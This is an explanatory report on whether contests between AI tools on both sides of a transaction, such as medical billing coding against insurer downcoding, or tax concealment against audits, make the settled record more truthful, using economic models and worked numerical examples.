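# What happens to truthfulness when rival AI agents contest both sides of a transaction

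## What record do the two sides fight over, and what would make it truthful?

In many transactions, the amount of money that changes hands depends on a written record of facts, and one of the two parties writes that record. A doctor's office describes a visit and sends the bill. A taxpayer reports an income. A private health plan reports how sick its members are, and Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays the plan accordingly. The claimant is the party that writes the record and gains if it reads one way rather than another. The payer is the party that must pay or collect money based on the record, and it can ask for evidence, run an audit or pay less. The settled record is the version of the facts that the final payment is based on, after any challenge, audit or appeal.

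The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which came out of a workshop with hospitals, insurers, developers and federal agencies, describes doctors and hospitals using AI to write up visits and assign billing codes while insurers use it to review the resulting claims. It is unclear whether this contest brings the settled record closer to the facts, partly because "closer to the facts" can mean several things.

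### One visit, from conversation to payment

A hypothetical patient, Carla, sees her regular doctor about her diabetes. Her latest blood test is on target, and the doctor renews her prescription. Carla mentions in passing that her cardiologist checked her blood pressure last week and did not change her tablets. The doctor nods and moves on.

Doctors used to write up such a visit from memory and a few notes. Now an ambient scribe, software that listens to the conversation, often produces the first draft. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) divides the process into stages. A device records the voices as digital audio. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript and tries to label who was speaking. A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note in the clinic's preferred format, and the doctor corrects and signs it. Each stage works only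 from the output of the one before, so a finding that the doctor saw but never spoke aloud may not reach the draft. In a simulated test of five products that Kuhn cites, omissions made up roughly three-quarters of all errors. Omissions are also hard to catch, because a note can read fluently even when something is missing.

Next, a medical coder reads the signed note and translates it into standard codes for diagnoses and services. Software that suggests codes to human coders is already widely used, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Newer tools may assign the codes without a coder. The codes then go to the payer on a claim, the formal request for payment. The note stays with the clinic unless somebody asks for it.

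Payers first check claims with software, as described in *Medicare Claim Review Programs* (2012), a booklet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The software rejects certain pairs of codes that do not belong together, and any claim line with more units of a service than one patient would normally receive in a day. A claim that gets through may still go to a reviewer, before or after payment, who can ask for the note and compare it with the codes. If the clinic sends nothing in time, Medicare's contractor denies the claim, and the clinic can appeal. According to CMS's *Medical Review and Education*, contractors focus their reviews where they expect problems, based on data analysis and the findings of earlier audits.

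The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that some private insurers now run algorithms that identify visit codes that look too high and automatically lower them. Paying a claim at a lower level than the one billed is called downcoding. Carla's doctor can then accept the lower payment or contest it, and the final code becomes the settled record of her visit.

### What the codes are worth

Office visits come in five levels. For a patient the practice already knows, Medicare in 2026 pays $24.38 for level 1, $59.45 for level 2, $95.19 for level 3, $135.61 for level 4 and $192.39 for level 5, according to a table from the American Urological Association. Level 1 covers brief visits that clinical staff can handle. For the other levels, the doctor chooses the level either by the total time spent on the patient that day or by the difficulty of the medical decisions, rated straightforward,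 low, moderate or high.

The American Medical Association's *CPT® Evaluation and Management (E/M) Code and Guideline Changes* (2022) bases a visit's difficulty on the problems the doctor addressed, the information the doctor reviewed, and the risk involved in managing the patient. At least two of the three must reach a given grade for the visit to receive it. One stable chronic illness rates as low and two rate as moderate, while managing a prescription drug is a standard example of moderate risk. Carla's visit, with one stable illness, one test result and one prescription, is therefore graded low, which is level 3.

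Suppose the draft note also contains the lines "Hypertension, stable. Continues lisinopril." With two stable chronic illnesses and a prescription, the visit looks moderate, which is level 4, and the clinic collects another $40.42. The hypertension should not count, because under the American Medical Association's definition a problem counts only if the doctor evaluates or treats it at the visit. Noting that another professional is managing it is not enough. Both lines are true, but they don't show that the doctor neither evaluated nor treated the hypertension.

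For a hospital stay, Medicare pays mostly by the type of case. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains the method. Each stay falls into a payment group according to the main diagnosis, the procedures and up to 24 secondary diagnoses. The group has a weight, which reflects how costly such patients usually are, and Medicare multiplies the weight by a base rate. There are 346 basic groups, but most of them split according to whether the hospital lists a complication or a major complication, and the splits bring the total to 772. ("Complication" here includes illnesses that the patient already had on arrival.)

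CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026) splits simple pneumonia into three groups. Their federal weights for fiscal 2026, listed in Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing file, are 0.6285 with no complication, 0.8059 with one and 1.3144 with a major one. The base rates for that year are $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, or $7,277 in total. Multiplying that total by the weights gives hospital payments of about $4,574, $5,865 and $9,565, before adjustments such as those for local wages. Listing one more secondary diagnosis can therefore raise the payment by almost $5,000.

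### Three meanings of "truthful"

A record could be truthful in the sense that every statement in it is honest. It could also be truthful on average, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out and the payer's total bill is correct. Or it could be informative, meaning that differences in the record track differences in the facts, even if every entry is inflated by the same amount. People tend to confuse these properties, but a record can very easily have one without another.

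Three hypothetical clinics each see the same four patients. All four have stable diabetes and stable high blood pressure and take tablets for both, but the doctor dealt with something different for each that day. Clinic A invents enough in each note to bill one level too high. Clinic B uses the same template for every patient. Clinic C writes only true sentences, but it puts the same two in every note: the diabetes is stable on its tablets, and so is the blood pressure.

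| What the doctor dealt with | Level the facts support | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: a cold | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben: blood pressure | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carla: diabetes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Dan: diabetes and blood pressure | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average level | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Medicare pays for all four | $385.44 | $558.80 | $380.76 | $542.44 |
| Is every sentence in the notes true? | | No | No | Yes |
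| Is the record right on average? | | No | Yes | No |
| Is the record informative? | | Yes | No | No |

Clinic A's record is dishonest and expensive, but a payer that knew about the extra level could subtract it and recover the facts exactly. This works only if the inflation is uniform. If one clinic inflates and its neighbor does not, the first appears to have sicker patients.

Clinic B gets the average right and comes within $5 of the correct total, which might satisfy a payer that cared only about its budget. Dan's doctor would object because he was paid the same as Ann's doctor for more work, and no one could tell from the codes which patients needed more care.

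A rule against false statements in notes would not prevent Clinic C's wrong codes, because no sentence in its notes is false. There may be no bad intent either. The American Medical Association's guidelines state that the main purpose of documentation is to support the patient's care, and a doctor treating Ann's cold has a good medical reason to record that she is diabetic. The code is also a statement, and it is wrong for three of the four patients. But a coder, human or software, who assumes that the doctor dealt with everything the note describes will choose level 4 every time in good faith.

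Official statistics on payment errors do not exactly match any of these meanings. The usual measure is the rate of improper payments. MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2026) explains that this term generally covers underpayments as well as overpayments. According to the CMS booklet, the agency adds the two together, so they do not cancel. Clinic B's total is almost exactly right, but its error rate would be 20 percent because it collects $35.74 too much for Ann and $40.42 too little for Dan. For traditional Medicare as a whole, CMS (2026) put the rate at 6.55 percent, or $28.83 billion, in fiscal 2025.

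Reviewers also compare the claim with the note, since they were not in the room. When the inspector general of the US health department checked podiatrists' visit claims, 56 in the sample complied with Medicare's requirements and 44 did not. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Podiatrists’ Claims for Evaluation and Management Services Did Not Comply* (2025) rightly counts missing or insufficient documentation separately from incorrect coding. A claim may fail for lack of paperwork even if the visit happened just as the doctor billed it, while Clinic C's claims might well pass.

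### Upcoding and the repair of undercoding

Upcoding means coding a visit or a patient as more severe or complex than the facts support. Undercoding means leaving out something true that the payment rules would have counted. Neither word implies intent, so Carla's doctor upcodes by signing a draft that makes a passing remark look like an assessment, even if the doctor doesn't notice.

Suppose that Dan's busy doctor reviewed both of his illnesses at every visit but wrote only about the diabetes, so the clinic billed his visits at level 3 when they should have been level 4. The clinic then buys an ambient scribe, the notes begin to mention both illnesses, and the clinic corrects the error by billing his visits at level 4. If the same scribe moves Carla from level 3 to level 4, it creates a new error. The claims show the same old code, the same new code and the same extra $40.42 for both patients.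 Both changes raise coding intensity, which is how severe or complex the coded visits are for a given group of patients, whether or not the codes are right.

Dan's and Carla's visits differ in what happened in the room, which the claim does not include. A recording would help, but GAO notes that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, and that few independent studies have measured the tools' accuracy. An insurer that lowers both visits to level 3 also does so without knowing what happened in the room, so it corrects Carla's record but makes Dan's inaccurate.

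Truthful corrections can make a record less accurate on average if only one party chooses which errors to correct. A clinic has good reason to look for visits it undercoded but, apart from fear of an audit, little reason to look for those it upcoded. Suppose Clinic B corrects Dan's visit but not Ann's. The correction is honest, and it makes the record more informative because Dan now stands out from the others. But the average level rises from 3, which was right, to 3.25, and the total rises from $380.76 to $421.18, when the correct total is $385.44.

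Higher bills are not by themselves evidence of false billing. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that AI-assisted coding would push up health costs even if the codes were accurate, because existing prices would apply to more complete records. That is a real problem for payers, but it comes from the prices and can arise even when the record is truthful.

### Tax returns and risk scores

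A tax return has the same structure, except that the taxpayer, who is the claimant, gains when the record shows less income. The tax authority takes the payer's role, although it collects money based on the record. It audits some returns and accepts the others as filed. Clinic C's trick is harder to defend here because an American taxpayer signs a declaration that the return is complete as well as true. Leaving out a cash job makes that declaration false even if every number on the form is correct.

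A risk score computed from a person's diagnoses sets how much Medicare pays a private plan for that person. The plan is the claimant and Medicare is the payer. In fiscal 2025, CMS estimated that 6.09 percent of payments to these plans, or $23.67 billion, were improper, and traced most of that sum to diagnoses that the plans' own documentation did not support.

The same company can be on both sides. If Carla gets her Medicare coverage through a private plan, her insurer is the payer when the doctor bills for a visit and the claimant when it reports her diagnoses to Medicare. It saves money by arguing that the visit was simple, and it earns more from Medicare if the visit note shows she has diabetes.

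## Does competition between two interested parties bring out the truth?

The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica point to a long tradition in political and legal thought which holds that competition brings out more information. That belief helped motivate the adversarial courtroom, where each side argues its own case. Economists have examined it with mathematical models in which every party does whatever serves it best. They look for an equilibrium, where no party could gain by acting differently, given what the others do.

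Whether the truth comes out depends mostly on whether we assume the parties can distort evidence or only hide it. If they can only hide it, competition works well, and sometimes a single party is enough. If they can distort it at some loss to themselves, a well-informed reader may still be able to work out the truth, but a reader who doesn't know how good each party is at distorting evidence will miss part of the truth.

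### Evidence that the parties can hide but not forge

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal any of them, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer can also tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase, including what hurts him.

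Economists call this reasoning unravelling. Suppose that equal numbers of visits deserve levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that each clinic can either show the payer its note or withhold it. If every clinic withheld its note, the payer would pay for the average, level 3.5. Clinics with level 4 and 5 visits would do better by showing their notes, so they do. The payer can then infer that the missing notes support level 2 or 3, and it pays for level 2.5. That prompts clinics with level 3 visits to show their notes too, so the payer can infer that any note still missing supports only level 2. The argument works without a rival, as long as the payer is suspicious of missing notes. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had already made essentially the same argument in a paper on warranties.

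A suspicious payer could easily get accurate codes from Clinic C, whose notes truthfully mention stable diabetes and stable blood pressure for every patient. Like Milgrom's buyer, who draws the least favorable conclusion that a report allows, the payer would assume that the doctor had addressed neither illness unless the note showed otherwise. Doctors who had addressed them would then start to write that down. This stops working once a template or an AI scribe adds "reviewed and assessed" to every note, because the phrase is false for some patients and the payer can't tell which.

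Payers usually can't detect withholding either. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the salesman's claim "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom mentions, but does not explore, the case of a buyer who can't tell how much data the salesman has. A payer reading a visit note is in roughly that position. An examination may be missing from the note because the doctor skipped it or because the scribe left it out. A payer who assumed the worst about every gap would underpay many honest doctors.

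Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled, but he learns less than the salesman knows. A reviewer with ten minutes for a very long hospital record faces a similar problem.

A rival becomes useful when the reader is less astute. According to Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the issue and the parties' preferences. Otherwise, competition is not generally sufficient, although it can make up for some of the decision maker's ignorance if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure simply: whatever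 the facts are, somebody wants them known. (Proposals to have two AI systems debate before a judge draw on a similar hope.)

Billing disputes seem to meet this condition, because the payer wants the truth known when the code is too high and the clinic wants it known when the code is too low. However, the payer often doesn't know what happened. Carla's insurer would like to show that her doctor did nothing about her blood pressure, but its main evidence is a note the clinic wrote. It may have a bill from the cardiologist who checked her blood pressure the week before, and an AI reviewer could find such a bill more easily than a person could, but the bill wouldn't establish what her own doctor did.

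Often the decision maker isn't neutral, either. An insurer that downcodes a visit is deciding its own case, and an outsider reviews the dispute only if the clinic appeals far enough.

The discussion so far assumes that the parties already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will make the effort to find it. Suppose one investigator must look for evidence on both sides and is rewarded according to the final decision. A second discovery may cancel the first and leave the decision where it started, so the investigator has little reason to keep looking. Two advocates, one for each cause, can be easier to motivate. In billing, this is a decent argument for letting clinics look for undercoding and payers look for upcoding. However, as Emons and Fluet (2009) point out in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, the model concerns verifiable evidence. If advocates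 can fabricate evidence, a reward for winning also motivates them to do that.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator's own investigations are on average as informative as what the parties know. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the burden falls on a party that would probably have good evidence if any existed, its failure to produce any counts against it. Medicare applies something like this when it denies a claim because the clinic didn't send the note in time. Shin's parties, like Milgrom's salesman, can choose which evidence to present but can't falsify it.

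The inference from silence also weakens if reporting has a cost. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* models this with opposed parties and finds that they typically don't reveal everything. The decision maker may even do better by barring one of them from reporting. In Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2011), the parties choose whether to testify and can also misrepresent the evidence. They never both testify. One party testifies if the evidence strongly favors it, and neither does if the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected.

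A doctor who accepts a wrong $40.42 reduction because an appeal would take half an hour does much the same. AI on both sides should help here, because it makes appealing quick. But AI can also make it easy to write a stronger appeal than the facts support, and the models in which evidence can't be forged don't include that possibility.

### Evidence that the parties can bend at a cost

A party's falsification cost is the total burden of distorting the record, including effort, tools and expected penalties. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies a single informed party with such a cost. The party almost always claims more than it would if the reader already knew the facts. The reader expects this and discounts the claim. A party that stopped exaggerating would have its claims discounted too, so even those who dislike exaggerating have a reason to do it.

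Discounting fails at the top of the scale because, as Kartik finds, some senders with the highest true values make the same claim, no matter how much they lose by lying. When the possible values have no upper limit, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) had found an equilibrium in which senders with different values always make different claims. A sophisticated reader can then work out the true value, but naive readers are still deceived.

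Billing scales do have an upper limit. Clinic A bills every visit one level too high, so it bills Dan, who deserves level 4, at level 5. If it took on a patient who really deserved level 5, the top level, it would have to bill her at level 5 too, and no subtraction could recover the correct level for both patients.

In Emons and Fluet's 2009 model, a judge has to settle a number, such as the damages in a lawsuit. The plaintiff wants it high, the defendant wants it low, and both know the true figure. Testifying costs a fixed amount plus half the square of the distance between the testimony and the truth, so slight exaggeration adds little to the cost and gross exaggeration adds a lot.

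If only the plaintiff testifies, he overstates the figure by 1, and the judge, who expects this, subtracts 1. If both parties testify, the plaintiff overstates it by 0.5, the defendant understates it by 0.5, and the judge takes the average. The judge reaches the right figure either way. When both testify, each has half as much influence over the decision, so each distorts the figure half as much. Together they spend 0.25 on distortion, compared with 0.5 for the plaintiff alone. But they pay the fixed cost twice, so hearing both is cheaper only if that cost is less than 0.25.

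The judge's sophistication keeps exaggeration from distorting the verdict, but a party testifying alone still exaggerates exactly as much as it would if the judge believed every word.

Emons and Fluet reach a more hopeful result for parties who testify in turn. They construct an equilibrium in which neither falsifies, because the second party would answer any exaggeration with one of its own, so the first would gain nothing by exaggerating. But the equilibrium in which both exaggerate also remains, and they concede that it's unclear why the parties should settle on the honest one.

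Laboratory evidence from a different game gives some reason to doubt that competition brings out the truth. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson gave several people information to pass on in messages they could distort without penalty. Full revelation was possible in equilibrium and occurred in some settings, but more often the senders exaggerated and the receivers learned only part of the truth.

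The judge in Emons and Fluet's model can correct for exaggeration because everyone knows how easily each party can falsify. A payer doesn't know this about thousands of clinics, some of which have just bought new coding software. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study what happens without that knowledge. People in their model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if they had nothing to gain from looking good, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise their action above that level. An observer who sees a high action can't tell whether it comes from a high natural action or from skill at gaming. As the stakes rise, or as manipulation becomes easier, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

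Manipulation alone doesn't cause this loss. As Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain, the observer can still recover everything in a standard signaling model, where people differ in one respect and high actions come more cheaply to those who deserve a high rating. Everybody exaggerates, but the order stays intact. If people also differ in gaming ability, the order breaks up. A high bill might then come from a clinic with very sick patients or from one with very good software. (Their main interest is how a decision maker should weight such data, which is a question about payment rules.)

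The 2019 paper also shows that revealing people's actions to more observers can leave the original observers less well informed, because people then have more at stake in how they act. A diagnosis in a medical record looks like a plausible case when it affects both a clinic's payment and a health plan's risk score, at least if the clinic shares in what the plan earns.

### A worked example in which both sides push

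Emons and Fluet model two opponents of known ability, while Frankel and Kartik model people of unknown ability who have no opponent. Billing has both an opponent and unknown abilities. The following example, invented for this report, combines the two features in the simplest way.

Let t be the true severity of a patient's case. The claimant pushes the record up by a and the payer pushes it down by b, so the settled record is

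r = t + a − b.

Each unit of r is worth s to the claimant and costs the payer s. Pushing costs the claimant a²/(2k) and the payer b²/(2m), so it costs less when k or m is larger. These costs have the same form as in Frankel and Kartik's 2021 paper.

The claimant increases its push, a, until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. The next unit costs a/k and brings in s, so a = sk. By the same reasoning, the payer's push is b = sm. Neither push depends on t, so the payer can knock the same amount off every claim without knowing the facts.

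Now let s = 1 and m = 6. Half of the claimants are hospital groups with good software (k = 10), and half are small practices (k = 2). The two groups' patients are equally sick on average, and t has a variance of 100, so patients typically differ from the average by about 10.

Hospital groups push recorded severity up by 10 and the payer pushes it down by 6, so their records settle 4 too high. Small practices push up by only 2, so theirs settle 4 too low. The errors cancel, and the payer's total bill is exactly right. Yet a hospital group's patient with a true severity of 46 and a small practice's patient with a true severity of 54 both settle at 50. The errors have a variance of 16, so recorded severity has a variance of 116. True severity accounts for 100 of that, a share of 0.86.

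Suppose AI then doubles every k and m. The errors become +8 and −8, so patients with true severities of 42 and 58 both settle at 50. The truth's share of the variance falls to 100/164, or 0.61. Spending on pushing rises from 6 to 12 per claim, but neither side gains from it on average.

Evenly matched opponents can therefore cancel the average bias and still make the record less informative. The small practices now lose 8 on every claim instead of 4, and that money goes to the hospital groups, so a payer that watched only its total bill would notice nothing wrong.

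Doubling the stakes instead of improving the tools would produce the same errors but raise spending to 24. Waste of this kind is common in contests. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) finds that a winner-take-all signaling tournament with N candidates wastes (N − 1)/N of the surplus, or half when there are two candidates.

The table shows how the result changes with other tools.

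| Situation | k, hospital groups | k, small practices | m | Errors (groups, practices) | Average error | Truth's share of variance | Spending per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 6 | +4, −4 | 0 | 0.86 | 6 |
| All tools twice as strong | 20 | 4 | 12 | +8, −8 | 0 | 0.61 | 12 |
| Only the payer's tools twice as strong | 10 | 2 | 12 | −2, −10 | −6 | 0.86 | 9 |
| Small practices catch up | 10 | 10 | 6 | +4, +4 | +4 | 1.00 | 8 |
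| Everyone has the strongest tools | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Pushing twice as costly for everyone | 5 | 1 | 3 | +2, −2 | 0 | 0.96 | 3 |

Doubling only the payer's strength moves the average error from 0 to −6 but leaves the truth's share at 0.86, because the payer pushes every claim down equally, while the loss of information comes from differences between claimants. The payer can therefore lower its total bill but not restore the true order of the patients.

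The example assumes that the scale has no upper limit, that nobody gets caught, and that the payer treats all claims alike. Real auditors choose which claims to examine, and models of tax compliance allow for this. A payer that pushed harder against hospital groups than against small practices could reduce the differences between them.

### When better tools need not hurt

Suppose first that the payer can tell hospital groups from small practices. This alone changes nothing, because an extra unit of downward push is worth the same against either. The knowledge helps only if somebody uses it to correct the record. Taking 4 off every hospital group's claim and adding 4 to every small practice's makes the record exact. Claimants still push as hard as before, because a fixed correction doesn't change the value of the next unit, so spending stays at 6.

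A payer seems to have little reason to volunteer the second half of that correction. If it only takes 4 off the hospital groups' claims, their error disappears, but the small practices' claims remain 4 too low. The truth's share rises to 0.96, so the record is more informative, but the average error falls to −2, so the record is less accurate on average.

Hospital groups would also want to pass for small practices, because the full correction differs by 8 per claim between the two. The payer therefore needs an indicator of k that claimants can't easily fake. Past bills wouldn't work, because high codes could reflect either sick patients or good software.

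Emons and Fluet conjecture that hearing both parties would be more valuable if the judge were unsure how well they can falsify. This is plausible in their setting. If the payer knew the facts and had to state them separately, a judge who knew that it always understates by 6 could add 6 and ignore the claimant. But the conjecture is less useful in billing, where the payer doesn't know what happened in the room.

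The prospects are better if tools equalize k. Suppose that small practices buy the same software as the hospital groups, so that every claimant has k = 10. All records are then 4 too high, but they rank patients perfectly, and anyone who knows about the extra 4 can subtract it. If everyone, including the payer, has tools of strength 20, the average is also right, although spending has more than tripled to 20 per claim. Cheap AI might well narrow the gap between large and small claimants. But it will widen the gap if the best tools go to those who already code most aggressively, and the gap may be widest in the years when only some claimants have adopted the tools.

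Better tools might also make true evidence easier to produce than false evidence. The worked example assumes that recording the truth takes no effort, which is unrealistic for busy doctors like Dan's. Suppose every small practice leaves out 4 units of true severity for lack of time, while the hospital groups leave out none. The small practices' records then settle 8 too low and the hospital groups' still settle 4 too high, so the truth's share is only 0.74. A scribe that only captured the missing facts would raise it to 0.86. If the same generation of software also doubled every k and m, the small practices would again be 8 too low, the hospital groups would be 8 too high, and the share would fall to 0.61.

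The effect therefore depends on which kind of evidence gets cheaper, and by how much. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models legal penalties based on evidence whose cost depends on what the party actually did. Such evidence can be useful even if it can be faked, so long as faking costs more than telling the truth. Sanchirico concludes that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice, even where it exists.

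*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* gives another reason to distinguish between the two costs. When falsifying or concealing information is costly, under some conditions each party reveals more if the others reveal more. When showing verifiable information is costly, each party reveals less if the others reveal more, and an additional party can leave the reader worse off. If AI makes genuine records inexpensive to send, it removes an obstacle to hearing both sides.

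Ambient scribes could affect both how hard it is to prove a true claim and how risky it is to make a false one. If the clinic keeps the recording, a doctor who discussed Carla's blood pressure with her can prove it with almost no effort, and a doctor who didn't takes a risk by adding it to the note. Without a recording, either doctor can click to approve a note saying the discussion happened.

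## What do tax compliance models predict when filers and auditors both improve?

In the worked example of two-sided pushing, the payer cut every claim by the same amount without investigating any. A tax authority, by contrast, usually changes a return only if an audit shows it was wrong. Economists' models of tax audits suggest that when filers and auditors both get better tools, the settled record can stay about as accurate as before while many more honest people go through an audit.

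### A fixed audit rate

Tax compliance theory usually starts from a 1972 model by Allingham and Sandmo. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory of tax evasion, describes the model as a choice under uncertainty. The taxpayer knows the odds of an audit and the size of the penalty, and decides how much income to declare, much as an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset.

Suppose a high earner can save $100 in tax by reporting a low income. If an audit exposes him, he owes the $100 plus a fine of $300. If the authority audits 30 percent of low reports and always finds the truth, cheating costs him $120 on average, more than the $100 he saves, so he stays honest (assuming that he cares only about the average). If he then gets software that hides income so well that an audit finds it only half the time, cheating costs $60 on average, less than he saves, so he and everyone like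 him cheat.

The audit rate in this calculation stays at 30 percent no matter how many people cheat. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) regards this as a major weakness, because a real tax authority reads the returns before it decides which ones to audit. A model with a fixed audit rate is also of little use for predicting what happens when audits get cheaper.

### A tax authority that responds

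In Graetz and colleagues' model, a taxpayer's income is either high or low, and the authority can't see which. The taxpayer files a report, and the authority then decides whether to audit. It wants to maximize taxes and fines minus the cost of audits. It might audit someone who reports a low income, but it has no reason to audit someone who reports a high one.

In equilibrium, some high earners cheat and the authority audits some low reports. If no high earner cheated, audits would waste money and the authority would stop them. High earners could then cheat without being caught.

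Let T be the tax that a false report saves, F the fine, c the cost of an audit, and d the probability that an audit exposes a false report. Let A be the share of low reports that the authority audits. Cheating then costs Ad(T + F) on average, while honesty costs T. If cheating were cheaper than honesty, every high earner willing to cheat would do so, and if it were dearer, none would. Some but not all will cheat only if the two cost the same, which requires

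A = T / (d(T + F)).

Now let x be the share of low reports that are false. Auditing a low report brings in xd(T + F) on average and costs c. The authority will audit some low reports but not all of them only if these are equal, which requires

x = c / (d(T + F)).

Graetz and colleagues assume that an audit always reveals the true income, so d equals 1 in their model, and letting d fall below 1 is an extension. The formula for A assumes that taxpayers are indifferent to risk, whereas the original model also allows for taxpayers who dislike it.

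Each side's behavior depends on the other side's costs. Cheaper audits reduce cheating until an audit is again barely worth its cost. They don't raise the audit rate on low reports, because the cost of an audit doesn't appear in the formula for A. A higher fine lowers both rates. Graetz and colleagues find that a higher tax on high incomes reduces cheating. It makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes catching a cheat more lucrative, and in equilibrium the second effect outweighs the first.

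### Concealment tools against cheaper audits

If T = 100, F = 300, c = 40 and d = 1, the authority audits 25 percent of low reports, and 10 percent of low reports are false.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 taxpayers, 720 have low incomes and 280 have high incomes. Among the high earners, 80 always tell the truth and 200 cheat when it pays. The original model also includes both types of people. In equilibrium, 80 of the 200 cheat, so the authority receives 800 low reports, 720 true and 80 false. It audits 200 of them and catches 20 cheats, so the other 60 false reports stay in the settled record.

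Suppose taxpayers then get tools that conceal income well enough to cut d to 0.5. The audit rate doubles to 50 percent, and the share of low reports that are false doubles to 20 percent. If the authority responds with tools that cut the cost of an audit to 20, the false share returns to 10 percent, but the audit rate stays at 50 percent.

| Situation | d | c | Audit rate on low reports | False share of low reports | False reports | Audits | Cheats caught | False reports left in the settled record |
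|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 40 | 25% | 10% | 80 | 200 | 20 | 60 |
| Better concealment | 0.5 | 40 | 50% | 20% | 180 | 450 | 45 | 135 |
| Better concealment, cheaper audits | 0.5 | 20 | 50% | 10% | 80 | 400 | 20 | 60 |
| Cheaper audits that find everything | 1 | 20 | 25% | 5% | 38 | 189 | 9 | 28 |
| Very good concealment, cheaper audits | 0.2 | 20 | 0% | 22% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

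After both sides improve, 60 false reports remain in the record, the same number as at the start. But the authority now carries out 400 audits instead of 200, and 360 of them are of honest low earners, up from 180. The authority spends the same total because each audit costs half as much. The burden on honest taxpayers doubles, unless their own tools make audits easier for them.

Graetz and colleagues show that if being audited is a burden even for honest people, the authority needs fewer audits to keep cheating at the same level, because the burden itself deters cheating. An assistant that answered the auditor's letters would remove some of that deterrence, so the authority would have to audit more often.

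The accuracy of the record depends on the ratio c/d, roughly what the authority must spend on audits of cheats to expose one of them. If concealment halves d and automation halves c, accuracy does not change. The audit rate depends on d but not c, so getting better at finding hidden income helps more than only making audits cheaper. False reports and audits both fall in the fourth row, where the authority's tools defeat the concealment and cut costs.

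An authority that judged itself by its hit rate, the share of audits that catch a cheat, would misread these changes. At the starting point, 20 of 200 audits catch a cheat, or 10 percent. After concealment improves, 45 of 450 do, so the rate is still 10 percent even though the number of false reports has more than doubled. When audits then become cheaper, the hit rate falls to 5 percent while the record becomes more accurate.

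Intensive audits of randomly chosen taxpayers would give better information, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, ran such a program at the time of the 1986 paper. But Graetz and colleagues note that estimates of noncompliance based on this program are too low if taxpayers can hide cash income even from those auditors. Tools that help taxpayers conceal income would make that problem worse.

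### When deterrence fails

The audit rate A can't exceed 1, so audits can deter cheating only if the detection probability d is at least T/(T + F), which is 0.25 with these numbers. Below that, cheating pays even if the authority audits every low report, so all 200 potential cheats will cheat. At d = 0.2, the fine would have to rise from $300 to more than $400 before auditing every low report could deter them.

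The authority may give up well before that point. If all 200 cheat, about 22 percent of the 920 low reports are false. At 40 per audit, checking them pays only if d is at least 0.46. At 20 per audit, it would pay down to 0.23, so deterrence fails first, at 0.25. Cheaper audits therefore widen the range in which deterrence works, though they don't change the audit rate within that range. They could also keep an authority auditing after deterrence has failed. If an audit cost 15 and d were 0.2, auditing all 920 low reports would catch 40 people and turn a small profit, but the other 160 would get away with it and all 200 would cheat again the next year.

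A limited budget can have the same result. When better concealment raises the number of audits needed to deter cheating from 200 to 450, an authority that can afford only 200 falls short, and everyone who is willing to cheat does so. Graetz and colleagues call this result disturbing, but they think it is largely an artifact of allowing only two incomes. In a related model with a range of incomes, people also choose how much to hide, and a tight budget makes compliance worse without making it collapse.

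The simple model probably also exaggerates how smoothly the parties reach equilibrium. An authority that finds few cheats this year may cut its audits, taxpayers may notice and cheat more, and the authority may then overreact. The formulas give the rates at which this cycle would stop, but the parties may not reach them, particularly if the tools on both sides keep changing.

### Honest filers and binding promises

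If the 80 habitually honest high earners also started to weigh the costs and benefits of cheating, the number of false reports would stay at 80, because that number depends on when an audit stops being worthwhile. Graetz and colleagues call this conclusion provocative and warn against basing policy on it. This conclusion no longer holds when deterrence fails, as in the last row of the table, where the 80 honest people are the only high earners who still report their true income. Software that taught them to cheat would then raise the number of false reports from 200 to 280.

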